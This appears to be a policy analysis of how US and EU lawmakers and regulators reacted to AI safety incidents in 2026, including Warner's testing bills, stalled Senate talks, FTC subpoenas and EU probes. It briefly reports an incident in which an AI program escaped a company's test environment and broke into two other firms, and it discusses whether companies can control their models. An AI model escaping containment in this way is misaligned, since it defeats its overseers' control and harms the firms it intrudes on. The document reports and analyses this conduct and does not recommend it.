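Warner, a Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had his bill for mandatory government testing ready before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so he can't have written it in response. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) described the bill on 21 July, the day of the disclosure. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) presented it as part of a package reflecting years of work, and he was also running for re-election. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from Rep. Obernolte's office with a section on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, is dated 2 June.

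In September Warner offered a second bill, which he described as "as pared down as possible".

| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising body | A risk board based at the government's standards institute | A safety board in the Commerce Department that sets enforceable standards |
| Access before release | 21 days, for the National Security Agency | 45 days, for the board |
| Incidents | Government databases | Reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

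PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) gives the July terms and also lists fines of at least $100,000 a day. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the September terms. The detailed deadlines for reporting incidents plausibly reflect the summer's breaches, but the basic plan, a board with early access to models, predates them.

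Congress's interest in AI safety legislation rose and fell within three weeks. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By 15 September they were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes how Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

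A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was seeking approval for a narrower bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that the companies would control. He called a wider bill "impossible" before the elections. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the 29th, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

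Warner asked the Senate that day to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent, and Ted Cruz objected. His objection doesn't show how the other senators would have voted. Cruz told the Senate that he shared the concerns and was writing a bill with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Roll Call reported that he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, preferred a role for "independent judges", and wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The advocacy groups had asked Congress to leave stricter state laws alone. Congress had argued about the same question before the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

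Brian Schatz, a Democrat who supported the bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and otherwise take up the issue afterwards. His position closely matches Kingdon's theory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner expected Congress to be away until after the election. The window may reopen, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* judged on 10 November that the elections had favoured candidates who back AI regulation.

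### Regulators with existing powers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the investigation began in the summer and that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The subject matter suggests that the incidents prompted the investigation, and none of the public letters discussed here had asked for a consumer protection case.

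The FTC relies on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so earlier warnings could matter as evidence, though they weren't written for that purpose. If employees emailed executives about a danger and the company then reassured the public, those emails are evidence of what the company knew. The same power could give the accord some force, since the FTC has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It is unclear whether the agency would do the same for a broken promise to hire auditors.

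By mid-October, the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts the companies' internal tests outside the Act.

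The planned investigations are probably the strongest evidence for a long-term effect of warnings. American and European officials learned of the same breaches at the same time. The Americans had no federal law written for AI safety and accepted a voluntary accord. The Europeans had the AI Act, and in 2023 legislators had defended its duties for the most capable models partly by citing the pause letter. The letter was only one influence on the law, but it came three years before the accident that made the law useful.

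### The case for accidents

Axios argues that people have warned about AI for a decade without causing anything like the reaction of summer 2026. OpenAI provides a more precise comparison, because the danger was the same before and after the breach. Its executives put the release schedule ahead of the two employees' request for better monitoring, but after the breach they interrupted training, and by October the company had widened its monitoring. The employees had been right, had told the people in charge, and had asked for something affordable, yet it still seems to have taken an accident to make the company act.

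Public resignations followed the same pattern. Jan Leike's in 2024 drew a much weaker response from Congress than Coxon's in 2026. Senators also cited accidents when explaining why they wanted a law. Andy Kim of New Jersey supported Warner's bill by pointing to incidents that companies had disclosed in the preceding weeks.

The breach became public on 21 July, but bipartisan talks in the Senate gained momentum around 10 September, two days after Coxon's posts. If the breach had been enough on its own, the talks might have gained momentum earlier. The August recess could also explain the delay, since Congress spends most of that month away from Washington and members returned with seven weeks of bad news to discuss. Coxon's posts may have only shifted the talks by a few days, or they may have greatly changed the result, and we can't tell which from the timing.

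### How a warning shapes the reading of an accident

People could interpret the Hugging Face breach in at least two ways, but the accident account treats an accident as something everyone understands in the same way. Yann LeCun argued that the breach was an ordinary security failure, in which a company built a poor test environment and a program got out. That interpretation supports better security and perhaps a fine. The breach could also be an early sign that companies cannot control what their models try to do, which would be a reason to slow down.

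Without earlier warnings, most officials would probably have accepted the first reading, because it is familiar. If a program had escaped from a company's test system in 2010 and broken into two other firms, the company would have apologised, paid for the damage and repaired the system, and hardly anyone would have asked whether the next version might escape for good. Officials asked that question in 2026 because scientists had been describing such an escape for years.

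News reports connected the warnings to the accidents. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) put Coxon's warning beside the Hugging Face breach and said the breach underlined concerns that companies can't fully control what they build. ARI and its allies told senators that the incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts, "taken together", demanded a strong response. Birkland's research on earthquakes and hurricanes supports this view of accidents. An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had much less of an organised community, and Congress tended to respond to them with relief money.

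The strongest sign of the warnings' influence is that the companies promised in the accord to monitor their models' alignment as well as their security. Ten years earlier, few people outside AI safety research used "alignment" in that sense, and an official who saw only a security failure would have had no reason to ask for alignment monitoring. The companies' own staff, who use the word daily, may have suggested it, but they too had learned it from the researchers who gave the warnings. Trump did not accept the rest of the argument. He told reporters on the day of the accord that the companies could regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people".
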